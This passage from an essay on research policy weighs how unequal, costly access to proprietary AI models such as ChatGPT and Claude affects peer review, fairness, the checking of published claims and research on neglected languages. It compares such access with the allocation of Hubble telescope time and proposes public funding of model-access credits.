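The rules also come too late for authors who expect the demand. A doctoral student who believes reviewers want to see the newest model may pay for it before submitting or give up on the paper, and no complaint procedure would record either case. To reach these authors, conferences should put the rule in the call for papers, where authors will read it before they plan their experiments.

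### When a small budget counts against a paper

Reporting costs should help authors in this position. A reviewer who knows that a study cost $203 can see that an extra $3,000 test is out of proportion. But the reviewer might conclude that a $203 study can't be important. Another reviewer might reject a $40,000 study because hardly anyone could afford to repeat it.

Dong and colleagues want reviewers to treat all four items as things to report and never as grounds for rejection. They warn that the cost item in particular must not become a way to discriminate against poorer institutions. An instruction may not be enough, since a reviewer who is unimpressed by a small budget can give another reason for rejecting the paper.

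Conferences could instead show the costs only to the area chair until a decision is made, then publish them with the paper if it is accepted. The chair could strike out reviewers' demands that the authors can't afford to meet. Reviewers would lose some information, but they rarely need to know the costs to judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

The amount paid can also mislead readers, because a low bill may mean that the team designed its requests well, and a bill of zero may mean that the model's owner paid. Authors should report the list price of what they used and say who paid.

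### Checking other people's claims

Better reporting shows readers how a study depended on a company's model, but it doesn't settle whether unequal access to that model is unfair. There are several arguments that it is, and they support different remedies.

Dong and colleagues begin with universalism, a norm that the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1942. Under this norm, scientists should judge a claim by impersonal criteria, regardless of who makes it. This implies that any competent scientist should in principle be able to check a published result, "given adequate resources".

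Those last words weaken the argument when the barrier is price. A historian who can't afford an API is in much the same position as a chemist who can't afford a spectrometer. The argument is stronger against restrictions that money can't overcome. A competent, well-funded researcher in Tehran may still be unable to check a result from Claude because of where the laboratory is.

This norm requires that others can check a claim, but not that everyone has equal access. When OpenAI shut down Codex, everyone lost access equally, and every paper that had used it became harder to check. A claim that 50 independent laboratories can test is fairly safe, even if thousands of others cannot test it. The norm is in most danger when only people chosen by the model's owner can check a claim, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview.

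### A fair chance to contribute

Merton also thought that scientific careers should be open to anyone with the talent for them. If two equally able doctoral students want to study AI agents and only one has a supervisor who can pay for the runs, the other loses an opportunity through bad luck.

Researchers without access may be at a considerable disadvantage. Dong and colleagues cite research in which authors who used language models for assistance published over 30% more, and other research that links AI tools to more citations. Neither finding shows how much access to models for generating data helps a career, because ambitious researchers may adopt new tools sooner, and help with writing is different from generating data. But if access helps careers at all, people without it fall behind for reasons unrelated to their ability.

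A poorer group can sometimes get access by working with a richer one, whose budget can pay for everyone's experiments. But the partner who pays will usually have a say in the research question, and the poorer group may have to drop its original question.

This argument supports grants for people with small budgets more than equal access for all. A linguist who never needs an expensive model loses nothing when a laboratory at Stanford can afford one, unless reviewers come to regard expensive experiments as normal. The rules on reviewers' demands therefore also matter for fairness.

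### People and languages that nobody studies

Unequal access may harm people who aren't researchers. Suppose ChatGPT gives worse medical advice in Amharic than in English. Patients in Ethiopia will be safer if somebody measures this, and Ethiopian researchers are among the people most likely to think of doing so. If those researchers can't pay for the tests, patients bear the risk without knowing that nobody has studied it.

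ACL Rolling Review removes one obstacle to such work by telling reviewers not to dismiss a paper for covering only a language other than English, since English-only research has the same limitation.

It doesn't matter to the patients who does the research. A team in Boston that hired Amharic speakers could also find the errors. This argument supports funding research on neglected topics wherever the researchers work, although local researchers probably know better which questions patients ask and which mistakes would be dangerous.

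### The owner's influence on the research agenda

If OpenAI gave every researcher free and unlimited access to its models, unequal access would no longer be a problem, but OpenAI would have even more influence on what they study. It could still retire a version that a whole field depended on, or block requests in one discipline and allow them in another. Dong and colleagues point out that providers "can decide which fields may use their models".

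Some of this influence comes from keeping the weights private. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, by Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, collects more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that require the weights. Outsiders could not have done the same research on GPT or Claude, so they can answer those questions only for models whose weights have been published.

Some of the people who write the rules also have ties to the companies. The GUIDE-LLM paper discloses that nine of its authors had received funding from OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this affected the votes, and the checklist asks other researchers for the same disclosure. But it shows how hard it has become to assemble a large panel of experts with no ties to the companies.

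A company can use such power well, as OpenAI does when it welcomes work on its own models' failures through its credit programme for researchers. The power is still excessive if researchers who depend on a model have no say in what happens to it and can appeal only to the company that owns it. Free seats and credits don't address this problem, but open-weight models help, and contracts that give researchers rights would too.

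### Somebody has to study the newest models

It would be irresponsible to leave products such as ChatGPT unstudied just because they are closed. Mozilla Foundation's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* argues that outside scrutiny helps users, regulators and the public trust that somebody has tested a model rigorously. If editors discouraged such research, they would leave the companies to test their own products.

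This is a good reason to reject a ban but not the rules. A team that studies ChatGPT needs only one sentence to justify using it. Dong and colleagues say that using the newest models is legitimate and often necessary. Even Rogers's rule only limits what reviewers may require.

The objection also makes unequal access harder to defend. If the public needs independent tests of these models, it matters more that so few independent researchers can pay for the tests or get permission to run them.

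### Cheap APIs and the effect of a ban

For researchers without their own hardware, a paid API is often the cheapest way to run a small study. Hosting companies sell API access to open-weight models too, so these researchers don't have to use a proprietary one.

A ban on closed models would do the most harm to researchers without the hardware to run open ones. A well-funded laboratory could switch to open models on its own processors within weeks. A lecturer in Dhaka might have no processors, no payment card that a hosting company accepts, and a university contract that covers only ChatGPT. For some languages, a closed model may also be the only one that works well enough.

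McLoughlin and colleagues propose only a preference, but reviewers could turn it into a ban by treating any use of a proprietary model as a flaw. To prevent this, editors should accept lack of hardware as a sufficient reason for using one, if the authors save their outputs and claim no more than the model can support. Editors could also ask more of laboratories that had a real choice, such as a group with its own computing cluster, which should have a better reason than habit for using GPT.

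### Telescope time and a seller's permission

Access to expensive research tools has long been unequal. Most astronomers never get to use the Hubble Space Telescope, and many universities do without costly legal or financial databases. If these inequalities are acceptable, it may seem inconsistent to object to the price of testing an AI agent.

Other inequalities don't justify this one, and many researchers object to them too. But a shortage can be managed fairly, as it is with time on the Hubble telescope. Astronomers from any country can propose observations, and panels of other astronomers rank the proposals by scientific merit. Since 2018, the panels haven't seen the applicants' names. The observations become public immediately or after a limited period, so people who got no telescope time can still work with them. The panels also have no commercial interest in what astronomers report.

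Private observatories, however, such as the Keck Observatory in Hawaii, give much of their observing time to astronomers from the institutions that help pay for them. Paid databases are closer to APIs, because anyone who pays and accepts the terms can usually use them. The main difference is that a second team can generally buy the same historical share prices as the first, while the model behind an API may no longer be available.

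Selling access has advantages over awarding it. One team's requests rarely use up capacity that another team needs, whereas two teams can't point one telescope at different galaxies at the same time. A researcher with an unfashionable idea can start right away without persuading a panel of established colleagues. And a purchase as small as $27.50 worth of labels doesn't justify the effort of a peer review.

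The seller's method of allocating access becomes hard to defend when it involves choosing among applicants. Anthropic chose the users of Mythos Preview based on how important their software was, and OpenAI decides which requests for research credits fit its priorities. In both cases, a company decides who may study its own product, and rejected researchers can't appeal to an independent body.

For expensive studies, a public funder could combine the two methods. It could buy credits from several companies, have panels award them without seeing applicants' names, and require the winners to publish the full records of their runs within a year. Researchers who received no credits could then analyse the records, as astronomers do with Hubble's observations. The panels could not make a company provide a model it withholds or keep one running after its shutdown date, but a funder that buys for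 thousands of laboratories could ask for both in the contract. No single laboratory is able to do that.
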